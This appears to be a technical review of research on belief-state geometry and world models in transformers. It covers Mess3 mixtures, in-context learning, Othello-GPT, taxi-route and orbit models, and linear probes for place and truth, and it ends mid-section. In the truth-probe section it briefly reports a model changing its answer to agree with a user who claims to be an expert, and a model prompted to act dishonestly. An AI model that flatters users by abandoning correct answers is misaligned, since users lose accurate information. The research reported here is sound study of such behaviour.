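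A belief state changes one token at a time, whereas attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. Simplex (2025) described this tension in a progress report. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adapted the update equations to what attention can compute, and could then predict the attention patterns and intermediate shapes that appear in trained networks. The tension is small for the coins because the log-odds are a sum over tosses, which a transformer could compute afresh at every position.

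### One block per source

Ray and colleagues combine several hidden Markov models into one. The combined model has the hidden states of all the sources, and no state in one source leads to a state in another. Each matrix T^(x) is therefore block-diagonal, with one block T_k^(x) for each source k and zeros everywhere else.

At the start of a document, let p_k be the probability that source k is active, and let b_k be the belief about its hidden state if it is. The whole belief state is then a list of blocks:

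b = (p₁b₁, p₂b₂, …, p_K b_K)

When token x arrives, the zeros keep the blocks from mixing, so block k becomes p_k b_k T_k^(x) before rescaling. Let q_k = b_k T_k^(x) **1** be the probability that source k on its own would have given to the token. Dividing by the total gives

b_k′ = b_k T_k^(x) / q_k  and  p_k′ = p_k q_k / Σ_j p_j q_j

The new belief state again consists of blocks of the form p_k′b_k′, so it keeps this form for a document of any length. Within each block, the belief changes as if no other source existed. The sources affect one another only through the probabilities p_k, which grow for sources that predicted the token well and shrink for the others. A coin has a single hidden state, so each block in the coin example is one number.

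Suppose half of all documents follow the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and the other half record flips of a fair coin with sides marked 0 and 1. The first three columns of probabilities are the pattern's block, and the last column is the coin's.

| Seen so far | Pattern, 0 next | Pattern, 1 next | Pattern, random next | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
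| 1 1 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first 1 changes the belief inside the pattern's block but does not change the odds between the sources, because it had a probability of 1/2 under both. A third 1 would rule out the pattern. If a 0 comes instead and the pattern continues, each further round multiplies the odds in the pattern's favour by four, and after five more rounds the coin's block holds less than 0.1% of the probability. Several blocks are active early in a document, but usually only one is active later.

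Natural text has both kinds of evidence. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text about a "Mr." who may turn out to be Dursley, from the Harry Potter books, or Wonka, from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The first mention of either name shows which one he is. When sources use the same words in different proportions, a predictor can distinguish them only gradually, as with the two coins.

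### The blocks in a trained transformer

To test the prediction, Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on documents from two versions of Mess3 with different settings. Each 127-token document came from only one version. Both versions use the same three tokens, so no single token is enough to identify the version. The ideal belief assigns probabilities to six hidden states, and because these must add up to one, it has five dimensions, while the forecast for the next token has only two.

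A linear map from the residual stream recovered the ideal beliefs in new documents with an R² of about 0.985. The R² for an untrained network was about 0.45, so training accounts for only the difference of more than 0.5.

The fitted beliefs also had the predicted shape. The possible beliefs about a three-state source form a triangle, and multiplying them by p_k shrinks the triangle towards a point as the source becomes less likely. Triangles of all sizes stack into a cone. The activations formed two such cones, and each document's points moved away from the tip of one cone as they moved towards the tip of the other. The activations also varied along fewer dimensions where the evidence clearly favoured one version.

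Ray and colleagues describe these as initial results. They used only two synthetic sources, with the same basic structure but different settings. They also started training from unusually small random weights, and report that the predicted shapes emerge most cleanly from such weights. Large language models train on far more sources, which overlap to varying degrees.

### Blocks, regions and tags

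If the activations are a linear function of the ideal belief, then for two sources

h = c + p₁W₁b₁ + p₂W₂b₂

where c is a constant and the matrices W₁ and W₂ fix the directions that encode each source's states. Once source 1 is almost certain, this reduces to h = c + W₁b₁. That is close to the formula for separate regions, in which each context has its own matrix. While the reader is still unsure, the activation lies between the two. The same ideal predictor can thus look like separate regions late in a document and like a continuous space near its beginning.

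A network does not have to use scaled blocks. Ray and colleagues point out that it could keep each source's belief at full size and record the probabilities of the sources separately, which would hold the same information in the same number of dimensions. Recovering the scaled blocks would then require multiplying beliefs by probabilities, which a linear map cannot do. The R² of 0.985 therefore favours the scaled blocks. It also counts against a simple shared code with a tag, which would have two dimensions for the hidden state and one for the tag, because no linear map could recover five independent quantities from three dimensions alone.

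But the blocks follow from assuming that the sources have no hidden states in common. Suppose instead that a scene can be in any of 50 states and develops in the same way in each of 100 genres, which differ only in style. Separate blocks would need 100 × 50 − 1 = 4,999 dimensions, more than OLMo-7B's 4,096. One belief about the scene and another about the genre would need only 49 + 99 = 148, and this is the shared space with a tag. Blocks could still fit if they reused directions, since only a few are active at a time, but the network would have to learn the same scene dynamics 100 times, once for each genre.

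*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) works out when a predictor can keep its beliefs about the scene and the genre separate without losing information. Every token must update the two beliefs independently. This holds if the genre affects only the style, but not if it changes what can happen in the scene, as when a carpet can fly in a fairy tale but not in a newspaper. A predictor unsure of the genre then has to track two combinations, a fairy tale with the carpet in the air and a news report with the carpet on the floor. Separate beliefs about the genre and the carpet's position would not record which position goes with which genre.

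In one experiment, five hidden processes ran side by side and jointly determined each token from a vocabulary of 432. A full joint belief about the processes would have taken 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would have taken only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. Replacing some tokens with random ones makes the five beliefs depend on one another. Networks trained on this noisy data still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps, although this made their predictions worse. When the noise was strong, they used more dimensions later in training.

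The economy argument for a shared space relies on an assumption about how networks learn. This experiment partly supports that assumption by showing that small transformers tend to separate independent factors even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. However, all five processes were active in every document, so the experiment did not test contexts that determine which rules apply. The two Simplex results are compatible if the layout depends on what the sources have in common. A model would then use a shared code for facts that behave the same way in every source, and separate directions for rules specific to one source.

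### A continuum of coins

Many differences between texts are matters of degree, such as how formal or how technical they are. The matching coin problem has a bag with a coin for every possible probability of heads, all equally likely to be picked. With one block per source, a predictor would need infinitely many blocks. Yet the number of heads k and the number of tosses n still summarize everything it needs. The forecast for the next toss is

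P(heads) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

After three heads in four tosses this gives 0.67, and after 75 in 100 it gives 0.75. One more head moves the first forecast to 0.71 but barely changes the second. An ideal belief therefore has two coordinates, the share of heads and the number of tosses, and nearby values lead to nearly the same predictions. This is a continuous space in the sense defined at the start. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) states the general principle that a perfect predictor's internal state should be a *predictive sufficient statistic*, a summary from which the next token can be predicted as well as from the entire text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports curved surfaces of such beliefs in Llama models.

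Persistence occurs here too. After 20 heads in a row, the predicted probability of heads is 21/22, and it takes 20 tails to bring it back to one half. A slow return is therefore compatible with a continuous space.

Riechers and colleagues found that with a few possible coins, the avoidable part of the loss eventually shrinks exponentially as tosses accumulate. With a continuum of coins, it shrinks as about 1/(2n) after n tosses, so doubling the number of tosses halves it. The losses of transformers trained on such data closely followed the calculated curves. Loss on natural text also falls roughly as a power of the amount of context, as it would with a continuum of sources. But nested grammar can produce the same pattern, so we can't infer from the shape of the curve whether the sources behind real text are discrete.

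### In-context learning as inference about the source

This theory grew out of attempts to explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on that task. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model treats the examples as clues to the kind of document it is reading. In their theory, each training document has one hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. The ideal completion averages over concepts:

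P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt)

If the concepts are distinct enough, the predictor's average over them provably settles on the right one as examples accumulate. If concepts vary continuously, the predictor may never single one out, but those it can't distinguish make nearly the same predictions, so its error is still small when the examples are long. In-context learning can therefore work with either discrete or continuous concepts, so the ability alone is not evidence for either.

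Xie and colleagues also trained networks on artificial documents with five concepts. The networks learned from prompts that used one of the five, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed when training had included only one concept, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training, which suggests they had learned only to recognise sources from their training data. Riechers and colleagues argue that any network that learns to predict a mixture of sources well must infer the source in this way, whatever its architecture, but their result also covers only sources in the training data.

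Large language models approximate this kind of inference, with systematic errors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared open models' forecasts with the ideal ones after giving the models lists of coin tosses. Before seeing any tosses, all the models favoured heads. Telling them that the coin was biased had little effect on models without instruction training, but example tosses moved their forecasts in roughly the right way.

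In one test, the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 tosses. The models adapted faster than a predictor that counts every toss equally. Their predictions were better described by a formula that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new toss. With γ = 0.9, for example, seven tails in a row would reverse the forecast after any long run of heads. Discounting old tosses makes sense if the source may change, but the fit doesn't show that the models learned to do it for that reason.

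*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. As the models saw more coin tosses, the smaller ones often stayed too close to even odds, while the larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. In another task, the models read a person's film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted a further rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A model can therefore represent the right context without making full use of it in its predictions.

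### Tests on natural text

Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers can't compare a language model's activations with ideal beliefs as they can for Mess3. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched the open model Gemma-2-9B for the shapes that beliefs would form. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as probabilities over three or four states would, and found 13 candidates.

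Such a shape can also arise when each feature covers its own part of the space, so Levinson checked whether a text's position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. It did for five of the 13 groups, and for none of three groups assembled at random. Only one of the five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also responded to steering. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one layer of one model.

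In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) made up for the missing hidden states by adding one. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote about 100 million tokens of text, Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about once every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea knew the steering and Gemma's probabilities, and could therefore compute the ideal belief about the active direction. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict the text without any information about the steering.

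A linear map from this network's activations recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The map's top-rated state was correct for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal predictor and 12.5% for guessing. A second network, trained on text in which the steering could jump from any direction to any other, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's R² therefore comes from recognizing the current direction, and at most 0.08 can come from having learned the order in which directions follow one another.

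The order of the states did affect the layout of their activations. Jerpelea averaged the first network's activations for each of the eight states, using only the part of each document before the first change so that no earlier state could affect them. The averages lay partly on a circle, and of the 2,520 possible orders around it, the true one fitted best. In the second network, the true order fitted no better than a typical one. Contexts with nothing in common can thus be close together in activation space because one tends to follow the other in the training text, so a smooth path between two contexts doesn't necessarily mean that their contents are similar. However, the circle accounted for only 38% of the variation among the averages, and Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses it. The eight states also changed only the writer's choice of words, and none had its own facts that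 the network had to keep separate from those of the others.

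## Small models trained on known worlds: one map or a patchwork of rules

Researchers can check a network's model of the world most easily when they built that world themselves or have an exact map of it. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on board games, street routes and planetary orbits. These experiments can show whether a network's model of even one world breaks up into pieces that each work only in some situations. Each network had a single, consistent world to learn, unlike the transformer that learned two versions of Mess3, so the experiments can't show how a model keeps conflicting worlds apart.

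A network that makes mistakes may have rules that hold only locally, a single inaccurate map, or a correct map that its output doesn't fully use. Of these, only local rules could be evidence for separate regions, and only if the network also encodes the same facts in different ways.

### Othello: narrow rules that share one board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but finding the colour of each disc requires working out every capture.

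Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as C4 or A7, with no rules and no picture of the board. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

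They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7%. To test whether the network uses this board, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour. The network's top predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not simply recalling familiar positions.

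Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which is why the linear probes for black and white had failed. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding a vector along one of the probe's directions was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

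This result also shows how the carry-over test can mislead. Because the players alternate, the direction that means "black" on odd moves means "white" on even ones. A probe for black trained only on odd moves should therefore score far below chance on even moves, even though the network uses the same code on both. A researcher who hadn't thought of the property being encoded might wrongly conclude that the network has a separate code for each player's turn. The finding isn't limited to one network either. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Llama 2, and found that they had learned very similar board features.

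The network's method for working out the board is less tidy. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer with only eight layers can't do this for a 60-move game. A 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues found that many neurons instead follow explicit rules about a few squares. One neuron, for example, becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the code for B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who has just moved. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It sometimes fires when it shouldn't, but later layers usually correct the result. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) builds on this analysis by fitting each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of questions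 about the board, to find such rules automatically.

Each of these local rules applies only to certain positions, but many apply to the same position at once and add their results to the same board code. Nanda and colleagues could use the same direction for "D4 is mine" in all kinds of positions, whichever rules had been active. The patchwork of rules is therefore in the weights, while the activations contain one map that the rules fill in together, rather than a separate region for each rule.

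The best evidence that the network changes its method comes from late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suspect that shortcuts are enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet when they edited the network's internal representation of the board after move 30, its predictions still followed the edited board, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use the shortcuts alongside the board rather than switching from one to the other.

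### Taxi routes: a good map and an unreliable sense of position

Legal predictions alone are poor evidence that a model has a map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that keeps no record of the board and chooses columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions.

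They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. In both, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Its recall is the share of these continuations that the model identifies, and its precision is the share of those it identifies that are correct.

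The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with travel times varied to imitate traffic, and on random walks. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. On the new tests, a perfect map would score 1 in every column. The researchers also tested Othello-GPT and a version of it trained on championship games.

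| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Networks trained on random moves did much better in both worlds. Random moves cover more situations, but the tests also suit these networks better. A model of expert play should give a legal but terrible move a very low probability even if its map is perfect, and the tests would then count the move as rejected. Its predictions may also rightly differ after two games that reach the same board, because the order of the moves can reveal something about the players. The networks trained on random moves are therefore fairer cases, and only the taxi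 model among them clearly fails a test.

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk model write 6,400 routes and drew a map from them, adding a false street only where a route required one. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were more than occasional random slips.

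They also forced the models to make detours by giving each proposed turn a fixed probability of being replaced with another legal one. At a probability of 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. Quanta Magazine described the 1% test as blocking 1% of the streets, which makes it sound milder than it was. The training routes had about 38 turns on average, so with a 1% chance at each turn, about a third of routes would include a detour. A single detour must therefore have been enough to ruin most of those routes. The random-walk model did far better, with 97% of its routes valid when half the turns were random detours and 74% when three quarters were.

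Vafa and colleagues concluded from these results that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), a later study of the random-walk model's activations, points to a different diagnosis. The researchers found a direction in activation space for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.6% of them, these directions identified the model's position with at least 90% accuracy. When the researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn was the one leading from there to the destination in at least one test for nearly every intersection.

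The model's activations also encoded the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a legal turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. A map drawn from the activations was therefore far more accurate than the one drawn from the model's routes.

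The model fails because it sometimes misidentifies its position on this map. It represents thousands of intersections as directions, and 244 of its 1,600 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them, so many directions overlap. The signal for the current intersection is normally strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. When that signal weakens, noise can make another intersection's direction stronger, and the model then favours turns that are legal there instead. In one common type of failure, removing the noise cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80%. These errors would also explain why the map drawn from the routes looked worse than one with random mistakes, since turns that are legal at one intersection can imply a consistent but false street at another.

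The signal weakens most when a ride has lasted at least 60 turns and the destination is still at least 20 turns away. Only 0.1% of positions in normal rides meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map. The detours create the same conditions by repeatedly pushing the taxi away from its destination. In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The model encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, but it failed the test on 94 pairs because it made errors later, during the continuations.

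The test is also very strict. It samples 30 continuations, and a pair of routes fails if any turn in any of them falls below the probability threshold. If each continuation had 40 turns and errors were independent, an error rate of one in 1,700 turns would fail half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression score rose from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller sample, with little change in the distinction scores. Many of the failures may therefore have been disagreements about how unlikely a turn was, rather than about whether a street existed.

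The random-walk model thus has a largely correct map that its output doesn't fully use. The shortest-route models did so much worse that this may not be true of them, but their results depend partly on their architecture and training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the taxi tests from making the network deeper and almost none from making it wider. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a network trained on shortest routes got a better compression score when it was trained to predict several turns at once.

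Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions in the model's activations, even if they are far apart in the city, while closeness on the map has a weaker effect. This similarity limits the damage from mistaken positions, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. It also means that activations form groups according to what can come next. A researcher who found these groups without knowing the map might mistake them for districts of Manhattan, each with its own contents. Clusters in a language model's activations could likewise reflect similar predictions rather than separate worlds.

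### Orbits: accurate predictions without a law of gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's explanation. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

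The *inductive bias probe*, developed to look for Newton's laws, tests how a network generalizes after a little more training on a small set of new examples. The probes used so far instead read a property from activations. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, so the rule the network learns reveals its inductive bias, which is the kind of rule it tends to learn.

The method is easiest to follow for a world with a finite number of states, such as Othello. Researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled move sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Let m(x) be the prediction for sequence x after one round of fine-tuning, and φ(x) the board that x leads to. The two scores are based on

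P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))  and  P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The first is high if the network treats sequences that lead to the same board alike, and the second is high if it tells different boards apart. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the probe measures how closely the predictions for two inputs agree across all the rounds and compares this agreement with that of an ideal learner given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses. The orbit network did poorly, often making similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

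Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and obtained five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A model that had access to the true state gave the correct law every time.

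Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The experiment doesn't show that the network has separate regions, because a single inaccurate function would be enough to explain the result. The researchers drew the five samples at random, so nothing in a solar system indicated which sample it belonged to, and no context could have selected a region. All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no simple law, a search for a short formula can easily find a different one for each sample.

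The network also could hardly have learned a planet's mass from its orbit, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The comparison model was given the mass directly. But this can't fully explain the network's poor force predictions, because they were also bad in our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass made no difference. In a version with two bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements, the network's predictions implied the law F ∝ m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but is still wrong.

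*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token with a random starting vector. Neighbouring intervals therefore started out unrelated, and the network had to learn from data which were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from the token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can't compute a force that depends on the square of the distance. In this respect the orbit network has a single but inaccurate map.

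With numerical coordinates and some noise in the training data, the networks learned much better models, and the kind of model depended on how far back they could look. Networks that could attend to a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. Those restricted to the most recent positions developed representations of the force. The reason is that for a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from just the last two:

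r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. A network that can see the whole orbit has no need for this formula, because it can simply continue the ellipse. Such a network may still have a world model, since the shape and orientation of the ellipse are facts about the orbit, even though it has no model of gravity.

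### Judging by internals or by behaviour

The Othello results differ sharply by method. A linear probe can read nearly every square of the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but a transformer trained on Othello did badly on the orbit study's inductive bias probe. It scored 0.70 for treating sequences with the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84.

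The two findings are compatible. The test sequences were different orderings of the same moves, so the first score measures whether a network ignores the order. A transformer can always look up the order through attention, and even one that encodes the board perfectly might use the order when learning arbitrary labels from 100 examples. On the second score, Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. A network they trained to output the full board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This resembles the taxi model's grouping of intersections by legal turns, and in both cases training rewards the network for predicting what can come next.

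They argue that the internal workings of large networks are hard to interpret and may not predict what a network does with new data, so they test behaviour instead. The result of probing those internal workings also depends on which categories the researcher chooses, as with black and white in Othello, while a behavioural test gives the same result however the network encodes the same information. Scores on the inductive bias probe, which tests behaviour, are also useful in practice, because networks that scored higher learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as deciding which player has more discs.

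Li and colleagues, whose paper defines a world model by a simple readout, explicitly take the other side. They argue that disputes about world models are really about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will extend to new situations. They use Othello-GPT, which has both a board model and brittle heuristics, as an example of a network whose world model explains only part of its behaviour. On this view, the network can have a board model even if it relies on narrow rules, and having one doesn't show that it has learned the general rules of Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, credits the network with an internal model of both the rules and the board. The evidence is much stronger for the board, because the neurons seem to contain many special cases of the rules.

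Answering the layout question requires internal evidence, because networks with very different arrangements of activations can behave identically. Behavioural tests are still useful for finding situations in which a map stops working, as the taxi study did for Beckmann and colleagues. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such situations deliberately in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on chess games and constructed sequences of legal moves designed to make the networks predict an illegal one. They succeeded against every network they tested, although some training methods and datasets made this much harder.

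## Probing large models: does one code for truth or place hold in every context?

Nobody has an exact map of the world that ordinary text describes, so researchers who study large language models usually pick one property, such as a city's location or the truth of a statement, and train a probe to read it from the activations. A good score in the context where the probe was trained is little evidence of how the model arranges this information across contexts, so the important test is whether the probe still reads the property correctly in another context.

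### Places and positions

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations, and they found a similar code for dates. Some of this information is already in the spelling of the names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a predictor on nothing but counts of short letter sequences in each name, and it reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. Garg calls this the floor and rates a probe by how much of the remaining distance it covers:

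U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor)

Garg set the ceiling, the best score that the full input allows, to 1 here. The published probes covered 63–77% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling, so the activations contain a coarse map of the world. For places within New York City, the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, and neither exceeded the floor of 0.33 by more than the floor's margin of error.

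The names appeared with little or no surrounding text, so these scores cover only one kind of context. We can't tell from them whether the code for Paris stays the same when a novel moves the city to Italy.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied relative positions instead. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model template sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations, and linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly. In a three-dimensional projection of a late layer, the vector for "above and right" nearly matched the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". Over four such combinations, the angle between vector and sum averaged 6° in the projection but 67° in the full activation space, so this additive pattern occupies only a small part of the activations. Every sentence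 stated its scene as fact, so this code too has been tested in only one context.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared a wider range of contexts in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts about, for example, the feelings or typical situations associated with each word, then measured how each word's activation moved. The words moved in different directions, typically 38–50° away from the average direction, where unrelated directions would be about 90° away. Part of the movement was therefore common to all words, as with a simple tag that adds the same vector to each, and part was specific to each word. But these prompts bring out different aspects of a concept and don't contradict one another about facts.

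### Truth across subjects and kinds of text

Truth is a better property for comparing contexts because researchers can ask of any statement whether it is true. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, and a probe trained on one set of statements worked on others. Garg trained a text-only predictor on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations. The published probes reached 97%, so wording doesn't explain the transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

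*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. A probe trained on facts like the boiling point of water could also identify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. That would be surprising if fiction had a region with an unrelated code. However, Frodo's journey contradicts nothing in the real world, so the result doesn't show how the model represents a sentence that is true in a story and false outside it.

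The probes failed in two other situations. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the instruction. The AUROC there was about 0.55. Yet a single probe trained on all the situations together did well in every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. After removing the general directions from the activations, they still found others that worked for only one kind of statement. Steering a smaller Llama model with most of the specific directions made it slightly better at preferring correct answers, while steering it with the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore contain a shared code for truth without relying on it.

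Some results look more like separate codes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one question set scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, while a new probe trained on the second set reached 0.99. The two probe directions were almost at right angles. But unrelated codes should give scores around 0.5, and reliably lower scores suggest a connection that the angle misses. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles predict carry-over poorly because activations hardly vary along most dimensions. They weighted each dimension by its variation, using

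cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where w_A and w_B are the probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in carry-over, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Probe directions can thus look unrelated even when they read much the same information.

### Facts that change sides during a conversation

The most dramatic failure of a truth probe comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Working at Google DeepMind with the model Gemma 3 27B, they wrote yes/no questions and balanced them so that "yes" was the factual answer as often as "no". They added each question to a conversation twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer word. On generic questions, such as whether sound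 can travel through a vacuum, they then fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe whose score φ(q, a) is higher the more factual it rates answer a to question q. With a⁺ for the factual answer and a⁻ for the other one, they summarized the result as

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The margin is positive if the probe rates the factual answers higher and negative if it rates them lower.

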